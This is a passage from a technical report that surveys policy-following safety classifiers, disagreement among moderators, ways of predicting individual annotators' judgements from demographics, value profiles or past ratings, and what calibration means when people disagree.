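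OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. Reasoning about every item is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner assesses. A model's written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt, which makes it an imperfect record of how the model applied that policy.

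### Smaller models from 2026

Later models are much smaller. Singh and colleagues' Nemotron model, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.85 across two custom-policy benchmarks. The best of the other models they tested, Granite Guardian 3.3, averaged 0.83. Having the Nemotron model write out its reasoning left its average at 0.85, but raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 in a scenario about games and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about film.

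Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached an F1 of 91.3% on Calvi and colleagues' test of unfamiliar categories, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Language models wrote the test items in pairs, with one item that fits a category and one that fits only a closely related category. Another model checked the labels, and the team discarded items that failed. The test therefore shows that both models can separate similar harms when the answer is fairly clear, but it contains few of the borderline posts that make moderation difficult.

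### Whether the model uses the rule

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the model applied the right rule. To test this, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and asked for a new verdict, which should then have been "safe". They also checked whether reordering the rules changed the verdicts.

| Model | Verdict became "safe" after deletion of the broken rule | Same verdict after reordering |
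|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B did worst on the deletion test even though its developers built it for custom policies. Some of the flags that remained after a rule was deleted may be defensible, because another rule in a long policy can overlap with the deleted one. When Li and colleagues deleted every rule, the models labelled nearly everything safe, so they weren't ignoring the policy altogether.

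Li and colleagues argue that a model reasoning freely tends to give the policy only cursory attention and fall back on notions of safety from its training. Their tests support the second claim better than the first. Qwen3-4B did better on both tests when it wrote out its reasoning, so reasoning apparently made it pay more attention to the rules, though still not enough. All of these models are small, and larger ones may do better.

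Their own model, LPG, first infers what the user is trying to achieve, then selects the relevant rules, and finally gives a verdict that identifies the broken rule by number. To save time, it does the first two steps in ten internal vectors instead of written text. On a benchmark with shuffled and deleted rules, its accuracy was 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8% and about one percentage point below a version that wrote out all its reasoning. Policies in the original benchmark have about 14 rules on average and as many as 91, so finding the relevant one remains hard.

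### Instructions or examples

An operator can also show a model past decisions instead of describing the rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two methods on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The posts came in four sets of 1,000:

- a random sample;
- posts that Bluesky had already labelled as breaking its rules;
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled those;
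- posts from verified organisations, which are rarely harmful.

Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had labelled, 34.6% of the similar posts and none of those from the verified organisations.

The prompt for the instruction method contained up to three kinds of text: definitions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers used those of Hive, the company whose system automates six of Bluesky's labels. The prompt for the example method contained ten posts for each label and ten safe posts. Typical posts for each label worked best. Choosing the past posts most similar to the new one worked much worse, because the models flagged too many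 posts, especially as "rude".

This table gives F1 with the full policy and with typical examples:

| Model | Random posts, policy | Random posts, examples | Similar posts, policy | Similar posts, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 on the random posts. The differences between the two methods are mostly too small to mean much, particularly on the random posts, where only about 27 were unsafe and missing one more would lower recall by nearly 4 points. With examples, Gemma 4 ran more than six times slower and the commercial models cost about three times as much, because the models have to process all the extra posts and their images each time.

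The detailed rules mattered more than the choice between instructions and examples. Adding the rules to the definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Human annotators in Röttger and colleagues' study benefited similarly from detail.

Models built for safety did badly on these posts. Llama Guard 4, which was trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral scored 0.13 with Bluesky's policy. It caught 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged 34% of all posts, so most of its flags were false alarms. Its high score on Calvi and colleagues' generated test is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary social media posts. Shieldstral may also have done worse here because it was given a long policy instead of the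 short questions it was trained on.

Examples can do much better when there are thousands of them. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built a system called CaseLaw for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. It stores 40,000 labelled posts and finds the 16 most similar to each new post. It then gives the new post the most common label among those of the 16 that are similar enough. If none are, it sends the post to a person.

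The team tested CaseLaw on posts about hostility between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then changed the policy, which gave 10,000 of the 50,000 posts a new label. CaseLaw's average recall across the four levels was 83.9% before the change and 82.8% after it. A fine-tuned model's recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, probably because it had learned the old labels. The recall of a general model with only the policy in its prompt fell from 49.8% to 46.1%.

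CaseLaw adapted to the new policy without retraining, but it needed new labels for the affected cases in its library, about 8,000 if the changes were evenly spread. An operator with only the text of the new policy could not have used CaseLaw so well. The result fits OpenAI's admission that large numbers of good labels can beat reasoning from a policy, while Majumdar and colleagues' results suggest that a hundred or so examples offer no clear advantage.

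### Why a written policy does not end disagreement

If a policy forbids content that is "demeaning" to a religious group, two moderators who accept the rule may still disagree about a joke that ridicules a belief without mentioning the believers. One may consider what the writer meant, and the other how a member of the religion would feel. The operator could define "demeaning" as "ridiculing people for their faith", but the moderators would then have to decide whether ridiculing a belief also ridicules the people who hold it.

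If a policy v settled every case, the probability P(y|x,v) from the start of this report would always be 0 or 1. But if four out of ten trained moderators flag the joke under the same rule, the probability of a flag is 0.4. The developer must then choose again between keeping the label distribution and keeping only the majority label.

Even simple rules leave such gaps. One question in Calvi and colleagues' test asks whether a text describes "any form of deliberate physical harm". The correct answer for a text about kidnapping is "no", because the test treats kidnapping as a separate category, but someone who sees only the question could reasonably answer "yes".

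In Majumdar and colleagues' study, the two researchers who labelled the Bluesky posts under a shared policy agreed with a kappa of 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues found with detailed guidelines. This probably overstates how well moderators would agree on difficult posts, because many of the 4,000 posts were easy and two people working on the same project are likely to develop a shared reading of the rules.

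The models also agreed on most posts. Agreement was lowest on the posts that Bluesky had labelled, where Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had an AC1 of 0.78. Like kappa, AC1 measures agreement beyond chance, but it is less affected when one label is much more common than the others. When the researchers asked both models to cite the rules behind their decisions, they cited similar rules where they agreed and noticeably different ones where they disagreed. For posts that Gemma 4 classified as rude and Qwen3.5 as safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of "rude", while Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions.

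In one case, a post directed a crude sexual insult at Christ and at the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it "intolerance" because it targeted Christian beliefs, and Qwen3.5 labelled it "rude" because of the language. Two of the researchers judged which decision was better. One accepted both, and the other preferred Gemma 4's. The two had largely agreed on the labels, but their agreement on which model had applied the policy correctly was low across all the disputed posts (kappa 0.27).

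Some of these disputes have little practical effect, since posts labelled "sexual" or "porn" both count as unsafe. But when the dispute is between "rude" and "safe", the choice of label determines whether the platform flags the post. On those posts, the two researchers agreed about the better decision only 40% of the time.

Longer policies can settle more of these cases in advance. Meta's policy is about 26,000 words long, compared with 3,000 for Bluesky's. But a longer policy also gives a model more rules to search through, and Li and colleagues' tests suggest that small models already struggle to find the rule that applies.

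Training data also tends to hide differences of interpretation. For content without existing labels, Bai and colleagues kept only items on which several language models agreed. Calvi and colleagues removed items whose original label a language model disputed. Singh and colleagues used one annotator for each item in their human-labelled image data, followed by a quality check, and they acknowledge that such labels can reflect the annotator's own reading of the policy. Lu and colleagues had moderators repeat their work unless a second review confirmed more than 95% of the labels. Their system sends unfamiliar posts to a person, but not contested ones. If the 16 most similar cases split nine to seven, the new post gets the majority label, as it would if all 16 agreed.

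## What best predicts an annotator's judgement

People who apply the same written policy still judge some items differently, so a model that predicts individual labels needs information about each person. Developers can give it demographic metadata, a value profile (a text describing the person's values) or a sample of the person's past ratings. In most direct comparisons, past ratings predict new ones best, value profiles come second and demographics add little. But language models usually infer the profiles from the same past ratings, so these results don't show that the values people state themselves would predict as well.

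### Demographics and new annotators

Orlikowski and colleagues combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators, all in the United States, gave 147,297 labels to 21,632 texts. Depending on the dataset, the annotators judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of a text, or the safety of a chatbot conversation. All five datasets record the annotators' age, gender, race and education. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict the label a particular annotator gave. They tested it on new texts labelled by annotators who were in the training data, and separately on annotators who were not.

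| Information added to the text | Annotators seen in training | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small improvement | Almost none |
| Annotator ID | Much larger improvement | Almost none |
| Both | About the same as the ID alone | Almost none |

An ID can't help with a new annotator, whose labels the model has never seen. Demographics could have helped if the model had learned, for instance, that older people tend to find swearing more offensive. The test made this fairly easy. The same texts could appear in training with other people's labels, so the model only had to learn how groups differ in their reactions to them.

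The small improvement for familiar annotators came mostly from rare combinations of traits. A dataset that divides people into two genders, six age groups, five racial groups and four levels of education has 240 possible combinations, almost as many as the 262 annotators in the offensiveness dataset. If only one annotator is a Black man in his sixties with a doctorate, those four traits identify him. Traits probably also identified each of the four paraphrase annotators in LeWiDi-2025.

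To test this explanation, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with annotators who shared one of the most common combinations. Demographics helped most for annotators with unique combinations and gave no consistent benefit for the others.

IDs also improved predictions of the whole label distribution, especially for texts that divided annotators. A developer who only needs to model a fixed panel can therefore do well with IDs and no demographics. This may not hold for every dataset. The team cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved individual predictions, but adding IDs made them less accurate than using the text alone.

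### Group averages and individual predictions

Demographic groups can still differ in their average judgements. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced POPQUORN, the source of the offensiveness and politeness data above. In that dataset, Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than other racial groups did, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Men and women did not differ significantly.

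Even when groups really differ, a person's group can be a very weak predictor of their individual ratings. If two equally large groups differ in their average rating by 0.2 standard deviations, knowing a person's group explains about 1% of the variance in ratings. With a gap of half a standard deviation, it explains only about 6%.

Research on simulated survey respondents shows the same problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested how well four language models predict individuals' survey answers. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the best model only matched a lookup based on demographics, which was right 58.9% of the time. A logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, all four models scored 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below the demographic baseline when they had to give a single answer.

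*Necessary for What?* (2026) also found that demographic records added little to predictions of individual answers. The records did improve comparisons between groups, but the group differences the models produced depended more on the demographic label in the prompt than on the individual respondent. A model can therefore reproduce a known gap between two groups by treating the members of each group as more alike than they are.

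*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, found that a model simulating respondents from demographic profiles alone gave the most common answer too often. When the model also had some of each real person's survey answers, its responses varied more realistically, though the improvement depended on the topic.

### How value profiles work

Sorensen and colleagues built their value profiles with two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. The decoder reads this description along with a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating.

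The encoder was an existing language model that followed a prompt, and the team trained only the decoder. Training both together might have produced profiles that helped the decoder but no person could understand. The team randomly split each person's ratings into two sets, one for writing the profile and one for testing the predictions. They also kept half of the people out of training. The decoder therefore had to make predictions for new people, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' harder test, but it could draw on some of their past ratings.

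For comparison, the team trained other decoders that received the past ratings themselves, the person's demographics or no personal information. They also checked whether the decoder used the profiles sensibly. On whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, it gave "moral" a 92% probability when the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a 94% probability when the profile put the collective good first. Another language model, shown two profiles and two such predictions, matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. The matching was easier because the researchers had picked pairs of profiles with very different predictions.

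### Measuring usable information

The team measured how much each description helps by the drop in loss on ratings held back from training. If L(∅) is the average cross-entropy loss with no personal information and L(g) is the loss with description g, the usable information in g is

I(g) = L(∅) − L(g)

In the joke example from the start of this report, the 30% of annotators who are sensitive flag the joke with probability 0.9, and the rest flag it with probability 0.1. Suppose half the annotators are older, and 40% of the older half are sensitive, compared with 20% of the younger half.

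| What the decoder knows | Probability of a flag | Average loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.34 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Age group | 0.42 (older) or 0.26 (younger) | 0.627 | 0.014 |
| Sensitivity to crude language | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.316 |

Older people are twice as likely as younger people to be sensitive, yet age provides less than 5% of the information that the value does. Past ratings would predict judgements much better than age. If a person had rated five similar jokes, the majority of those ratings would show with 99% accuracy whether the person was sensitive.

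"Usable" here means usable by the decoder, so the measure excludes any clue in a description that the decoder can't use.

Sorensen and colleagues applied the measure to six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Answering US opinion surveys | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Judging whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Judging whether chatbot conversations are toxic | 160 | 65,000 |
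| Hatespeech-Kumar | Identifying hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| PRISM | Choosing between chatbot responses | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Giving opinions on UK issues | 259 | 3,100 |

Past ratings carried the most usable information in the four large datasets. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of it. The results for PRISM and Habermas-Likert showed the same pattern but were much noisier.

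The quality of the profile depended on the encoder. Profiles from two smaller Gemma models helped on three of the large datasets but made no significant difference on DICES. The 4,500 "raters" in ValuePrism are values, rights and duties rather than people, so its results show that a decoder can apply many different values, but they don't show how well a profile describes a person.

Demographics usually gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement. OpinionQA was the exception because its demographic data include political affiliation, which strongly predicts answers to political questions. It was also the only dataset where demographics were more informative than the profiles. Where both were available, combining them generally worked best, so demographics may capture something that a profile misses. However, they add little to a good sample of past ratings, as ablations in LeWiDi-2025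 also showed.

### Grouping people by their values

A separate profile for every person may be unnecessary, and it raises privacy concerns. Sorensen and colleagues therefore tried to describe everyone in a dataset with just a few profiles:

1. Pick 100 value profiles at random as candidates.
2. Have the decoder predict ratings under each candidate.
3. Calculate how badly each candidate predicts each person's known ratings.
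4. Search for the two, four or eight candidates that give the lowest total loss when each person gets the best one for them.
5. Assign new people to a group using some of their own ratings.

The people don't need to have rated any of the same items, because the decoder can predict every item under every profile.

Two groups kept 60% of the usable information in DICES and 51% in OpinionQA. With eight groups, predictions for these datasets were about as good as with individual profiles. Grouping worked less well on Hatespeech-Kumar and ValuePrism, but still kept at least 20% of the information.

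In OpinionQA, the two groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, even though the encoder had no data on anyone's politics. In DICES, one group tolerated offensive language and defined toxicity narrowly, while the other reacted strongly to negativity and potential harm. When the team used four groups for DICES, each had a similar demographic mix. A developer who balanced the annotators by age, gender and race could still end up with too many tolerant or too many sensitive people.

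The profile groups also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic trait. In DICES, two profile groups predicted ratings better than a division by country. In Hatespeech-Kumar and OpinionQA, four profile groups did better than divisions by religiosity and political ideology. The comparison somewhat favours the profiles, because assigning a person to a profile group requires several of their ratings, whereas assigning them to a demographic group requires one answer.

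### Predicting individual ratings of harm

Li, Mire and colleagues (*PLURIHARMS*, 2026) tested how well past ratings and value profiles predict a person's judgement of how harmful a request to a chatbot is. They had a language model write over 62,000 requests of varying harmfulness and selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range, where people are more likely to disagree. The same 100 people rated all 150 from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a request for help with child trafficking marked 100.

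The researchers used 100 of the requests to describe each person and tested predictions on the other 50. The table shows the average size of GPT-4.1's errors, with the whole scale counting as 1:

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing about people's ratings | 0.263 |
| Everyone's average ratings of the 100 requests | 0.254 |
| A value profile inferred from the person's ratings | 0.233 |
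| The person's own ratings | 0.196 |

Examples of average ratings lowered the error only slightly, whereas the person's own ratings lowered it by about a quarter. The remaining error was almost 20 points on the 100-point scale, and the newer GPT-5 did no better, at 19.5 points.

The value profile provided about 45% of the improvement that the full ratings did, less than the 70% we would expect from Sorensen and colleagues' results. The two figures use different measures, and GPT-4.1, unlike their decoder, had no special training in using profiles. Ratings on a 100-point scale may also be harder to summarize. Past ratings show whether someone avoids extreme scores or tends to choose round numbers, and a description of values could easily leave this out.

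### Why surveyed traits explained so little

The participants in PluriHarms also completed questionnaires about their values, moral beliefs, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. Li and colleagues reduced the answers to three broad factors, which together with demographics explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Adding interactions between these traits, such as education combined with empathy and moral concern, raised this to 6.9%.

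The study's design keeps these percentages low. Much of the variation in ratings comes from the requests, which range from harmless to plainly dangerous. A person's age or score on a values survey is the same for all 150 requests, so in this analysis such traits could only explain why some people gave higher ratings on average than others. If those differences between people made up 10% of the total variance, for example, traits that explained 2.3% of the total would account for almost a quarter of them.

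The study is also too small to estimate the effect of each trait precisely. The 15,000 ratings come from 100 people, and the model with interactions used 24 predictors. In an ordinary regression, 24 predictors unrelated to the ratings would explain about a quarter of the variation in 100 people's average ratings by chance. The researchers' model adjusted for differences between requests but not between raters, which probably makes some traits look more significant than they are.

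Traits may also affect how people react to particular kinds of request. Li and colleagues found, for instance, that people who leaned towards authority and power gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children. These effects were statistically significant but small, and the 2.3% and 6.9% figures exclude them.

### How many past ratings are enough

Past ratings are less useful when there are few of them. PRISM has about six conversations per person, and in Chen and colleagues' analysis of it, learning from each person's other ratings how much they valued features such as length lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. A better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

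The participants had lasting differences in taste, especially over length. But when the researchers estimated each person's preferences from each half of their conversations, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02 on average. Simulations showed that agreement this poor is expected with so few conversations, even when the differences are real.

The returning participants in *PRISM-X* also compared chatbots. They preferred a model trained on their own past ratings to an unmodified model, but only slightly preferred it to one trained on everyone's ratings. Unlike the raters in PluriHarms, each PRISM participant had written their own prompts, so their ratings covered different topics and gave less information about how they differed from other people.

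Relevance can matter as much as quantity. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, studied a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They predicted users' verdicts from comments that the users had written elsewhere in the forum:

| Comments given to the model | Accuracy | F1 |
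|---|---|---|
| 5 chosen at random | 67.1% | 58.1% |
| 5 most similar to the new conflict | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| 30 most similar to the new conflict | 68.8% | 59.2% |

Five relevant comments worked better than thirty, perhaps because the later ones were less relevant. Accuracy is a weak measure here because about 70% of verdicts clear the person who asked, so a model that always predicted that verdict would do almost as well as the ones tested. F1 is better because it penalizes a model for ignoring the less common verdict.

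An annotator's judgements on other tasks can also help predict their judgement on a new one. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, predicted which values people saw in a text. Their language model did better when it also received examples of how the same person had labelled sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics.

### Inferred values and stated values

A value profile that predicts a person's ratings shows that their earlier ratings contain useful information, but not that the person would agree with the profile. Sorensen and colleagues call the profiles "guesses" and note that different values could produce the same ratings. Someone who marks few comments as hateful may care about free speech, be used to coarse language or have rushed through the task. All three explanations might predict the next rating equally well, but only the first is a value the person would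 likely declare.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared inferred values with stated ones. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month, and a language model then used the chats to predict their answers to a standard questionnaire about 19 values. Its predictions matched the participants' answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so people's confidence in such a system is a poor test of its accuracy.

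Sorensen's team suggest people could write their own profiles or correct inferred ones. Participants in *PRISM-X* favoured personalization methods that ask for their preferences over methods that infer them from chat histories, demographics or psychological profiles. These are good reasons to use stated values even if they predict less well.

### Moral values and offensive language

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of stated values here. In it, 4,309 people in 21 countries each rated the offensiveness of about 40 social media comments on a five-point scale. They then completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. One statement about care, quoted in the dataset's paper, *D3CODE* (2024), is "Everyone should try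 to comfort people who are going through something hard".

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. People who cared more about avoiding harm than others in their country gave higher offensiveness ratings. Ratings were 0.14 higher for each extra point on the five-point care scale and 0.05 higher for each extra point on purity. Both effects were statistically significant.

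But they are small. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, they would explain only about 1% of the variance in ratings, given the spread of ratings Davani and colleagues report. So the care score leaves most of the 39.5% unexplained. The rest may come from other values, people's experiences or how they use the scale. Past ratings can capture all of these, which probably explains much of their advantage.

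Values that relate closely to the task may predict an annotator's judgement better than general moral concerns do. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, asked 43 people in the UK to label online posts as sexist or not, and measured three attitudes with standard questionnaires. People who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely to label a post sexist, while those who scored high on hostility to feminism or on support for social hierarchies were less likely to.

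Gender was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several traits at once, but this is weak evidence that attitudes matter more. The adjusted p-value was 0.073 for gender and 0.039 for the significant attitudes, and a sample of 43 people is too small to distinguish these results reliably. People with very high authoritarianism scores showed no significant effect, which is odd if authoritarianism drives the labels.

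Jiang and colleagues then gave language models information about the annotators. Descriptions of the annotators' attitudes could improve the models' predictions, and short, well-structured descriptions that also included demographics worked best.

Demographics can't simply replace a values questionnaire. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of online "cancelling", found no significant relationship between annotators' moral foundations and their gender, age or type of involvement in the issue. When the researchers grouped annotators by their questionnaire answers, people of different generations were spread evenly across the groups.

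None of these studies compares stated values, inferred profiles and past ratings as predictors for the same people. PluriHarms has the data to do so, but its tests of language models used only past ratings and profiles inferred from them. Chen and colleagues came closest by comparing stated priorities with past ratings, but neither detectably improved the ranking of responses.

### Country as a stand-in for cultural values

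Few safety datasets include a values questionnaire, so researchers sometimes use a rater's country instead. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined eight safety datasets with raters from several countries. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone by country of birth or longest residence, or by current country of residence or nationality in the four datasets that recorded neither. The zones group countries with similar World Values Survey results and related histories, so "Latin America" includes the Philippines.

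Cultural zone improved predictions beyond age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity in six of the eight datasets. The improvement was modest, reducing the unexplained differences between raters by 4.6% on average. The largest reduction was 18.5%, in a dataset about stereotypes in generated images.

A cultural zone is only a guess about what an individual values, because a secular person from a religious country gets the same zone as a devout neighbour. The zone is therefore closer to demographic metadata than to a declared value, and Davani and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the variation lies within countries.

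Country can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups using the same two scales as EVALUESTEER, which run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. They count an item as culturally sensitive if it is likely that only one group would call it unsafe. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries called one angry comment about the Catholic Church unsafe, while all five from traditional, self-expression countries did.

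About 10% of items were culturally sensitive in most of the datasets, but the measure is unreliable when groups are small. If two groups had three raters each, and every rater had the same 20% chance of calling an item unsafe, the method would label about 11% of items culturally sensitive by chance. DICES had about 52 raters per item and a rate of 13.1%, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With a stricter cutoff, the overall rate fell to about 3%.

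Language models were poor substitutes for raters from these groups. On the only dataset tested that covered all four groups, neither trained nor prompted models consistently beat a rule that labeled every item unsafe. A trained model was more useful for finding culturally sensitive items, so a developer could use one to choose which items to send to a more diverse panel.

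## What calibration means under each approach

Most of the models described so far output probabilities, and users need to know what a figure such as 0.34 refers to. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When annotators disagree, a model could be calibrated to at least three different sets of frequencies, and it can match one but not another.

### Three targets

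Take the joke with crude language again, with its 70% of tolerant annotators and 30% of sensitive ones.

| Target | What the prediction should match | Perfect output for the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The share of all annotators who flag the item | 0.34 |
| Value | The share of people with a given value who flag it | 0.1 (tolerant) or 0.9 (sensitive) |
| Confidence | How often the model's own answers are correct | Depends on what counts as correct |

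If the majority label counts as correct, the right answer for the joke is "safe", and a model that has learned this should be 100% confident. For a safety model with a written policy, the correct answer is whatever the policy requires. If such a model is 80% confident in each of a set of verdicts, about 80% of them should be right, however many people dislike the policy.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item that splits annotators 60/40. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, because its answer is correct. But anyone who read that 100% as a forecast of the vote would conclude that nobody disagrees.

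In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) measured how far two of these targets diverge in practice. For each of 3,113 sentence pairs, 100 people labelled whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained the same small language model on different versions of these labels. One version used label smoothing, which adds some uncertainty to every majority label regardless of how people voted. At the strength shown here, the majority label gets 0.8 and the other two get 0.1 each.

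| Training labels | Calibration error against the majority label | Calibration error against the annotators' shares | Correlation between predicted and actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed majority label | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.460 |
| Label distribution | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.643 |

The model trained on majority labels is best in the first column and worst in the second. If 62% of people choose a label and a model gives it 0.62, the model counts as underconfident in the first column, because the majority label is always scored as correct there. The models' accuracy was nearly the same (76.9% for majority labels and 77.8% for label distributions), so they differ almost entirely in what their probabilities mean.

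The last column measures how well a model identifies the items that divide annotators, which calibration does not capture. Suppose one joke has a flag rate of 0.08 and another a rate of 0.60. A model that outputs 0.34 for both is perfectly calibrated across the two, but its outputs don't show which joke is contested. Label smoothing has the same weakness, since it brought the probabilities closer to the annotators' shares on average but made the model no better at identifying the pairs that divided people.

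### Population weights

A value-conditioned model that is perfect for both groups outputs 0.1 and 0.9 for the joke. To work out how contested the joke is overall, a developer also has to know how common each value is. The true 70/30 weights give an overall rate of 0.34. Without population data, the developer might weight the two values equally and get 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50. The joke would then seem to split people evenly, although the model made no mistake about either group. With two groups, the error in the overall rate is the error in the assumed share multiplied by the gap between the groups' rates, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Wrong weights therefore cause the largest errors on items that divide the groups most, and no error on items that both groups flag equally often.

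A model trained on label distributions learns the weights automatically, but they reflect whoever labelled the data. If the service's users are more sensitive than its annotators, 0.34 is too low for them, and the service can't correct it from that number alone.

Nor does a perfect 0.34 reveal that there are two groups, since a population without any such division could produce the same rate.

### Calibration within value groups

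A model can match the whole population and be badly wrong for every group in it, as an output of 0.34 is for both the tolerant and the sensitive groups. Multicalibration means that a model is calibrated for each of many groups. Parappan and Henao (2026) trained models with this aim in *Labels have Human Values*. They learn an embedding for each value group and add it to the embedding of the text. During training, they penalize the model if its predictions for a group don't match that group's overall label frequencies.

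To test calibration, they sorted the predictions for each group into ten bins and plotted the average prediction in each bin against the observed frequency. They then fitted a straight line. A perfect model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The table shows the average slope over the groups, with the standard deviation between groups in brackets:

| Dataset | How annotations were grouped | Slope, group not given | Slope, group given |
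|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism | Ten universal values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz | 0.53 (0.30) | 0.98 (0.10) |
| HH-RLHF (preferences between chatbot responses) | Seven values, such as empathy and civility | 0.94 (0.55) | 1.02 (0.05) |
| DICES | Demographics | 0.95 (0.07) | 1.03 (0.03) |
| D3CODE | Demographics | 0.72 (0.14) | 1.00 (0.15) |

On ValuePrism, the model without groups also had an average intercept of 0.31. Using the average slope and intercept, a prediction of 0.2 corresponded to an observed frequency of about 0.42, and a prediction of 0.8 to about 0.73. The nearly perfect average slope of 0.94 in the HH-RLHF row is misleading, because slopes varied so much between values that the model must have been far too confident for some and not confident enough for others.

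The ValuePrism result probably overstates how well the method works. GPT-4o assigned each annotation to its values after reading a text that included the explanation of the label, so the group may partly reveal the label. Age, gender and region can't reveal the label this way, and on D3CODE they still raised the average slope from 0.72 to 1.00. But as calibration for groups improved on that dataset, the model got worse at predicting labels that went against the majority. Its score on those labels fell from 0.31 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Parappan and Henao attribute this to the dataset's limited demographic data, which put people who behave differently in the same group.

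### Sampling noise

All of these tests compare predictions with the labels of a limited number of people. If five annotators drawn at random judge the joke, the share who flag it will never be exactly 0.34, because it can only be a multiple of 0.2:

| Flags out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 12.5% | 32.3% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The standard error of the observed share is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 5), or about 0.21. A perfect prediction has an expected squared error equal to the square of this, about 0.045. A model that wrongly outputs 0.40 does only slightly worse, at 0.0485. If every item were like this joke, about 200 items with five annotators each would be needed for the gap between the two models to reach twice its standard error. With 100 annotators per item, ten items would be enough.

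Small panels also make people look more united than they are. The entropy of a 0.34/0.66 split is 0.641, but the average entropy of the observed splits in the table is 0.522, partly because one panel in eight is unanimous for "safe". *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) analyses this bias for emotion labels and notes that earlier work on disagreement had not addressed it. For a yes-or-no label, a simple alternative is to calculate the share of pairs within the panel who disagree. On average, this equals the true chance that two people disagree, whatever the panel's size.

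A calibration plot is much less noisy because it pools many items. If a model outputs 0.34 for 1,000 items and each has one label, the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.015. A few annotators per item are therefore enough to check whether a model is calibrated overall, but not to check its prediction for any single item.

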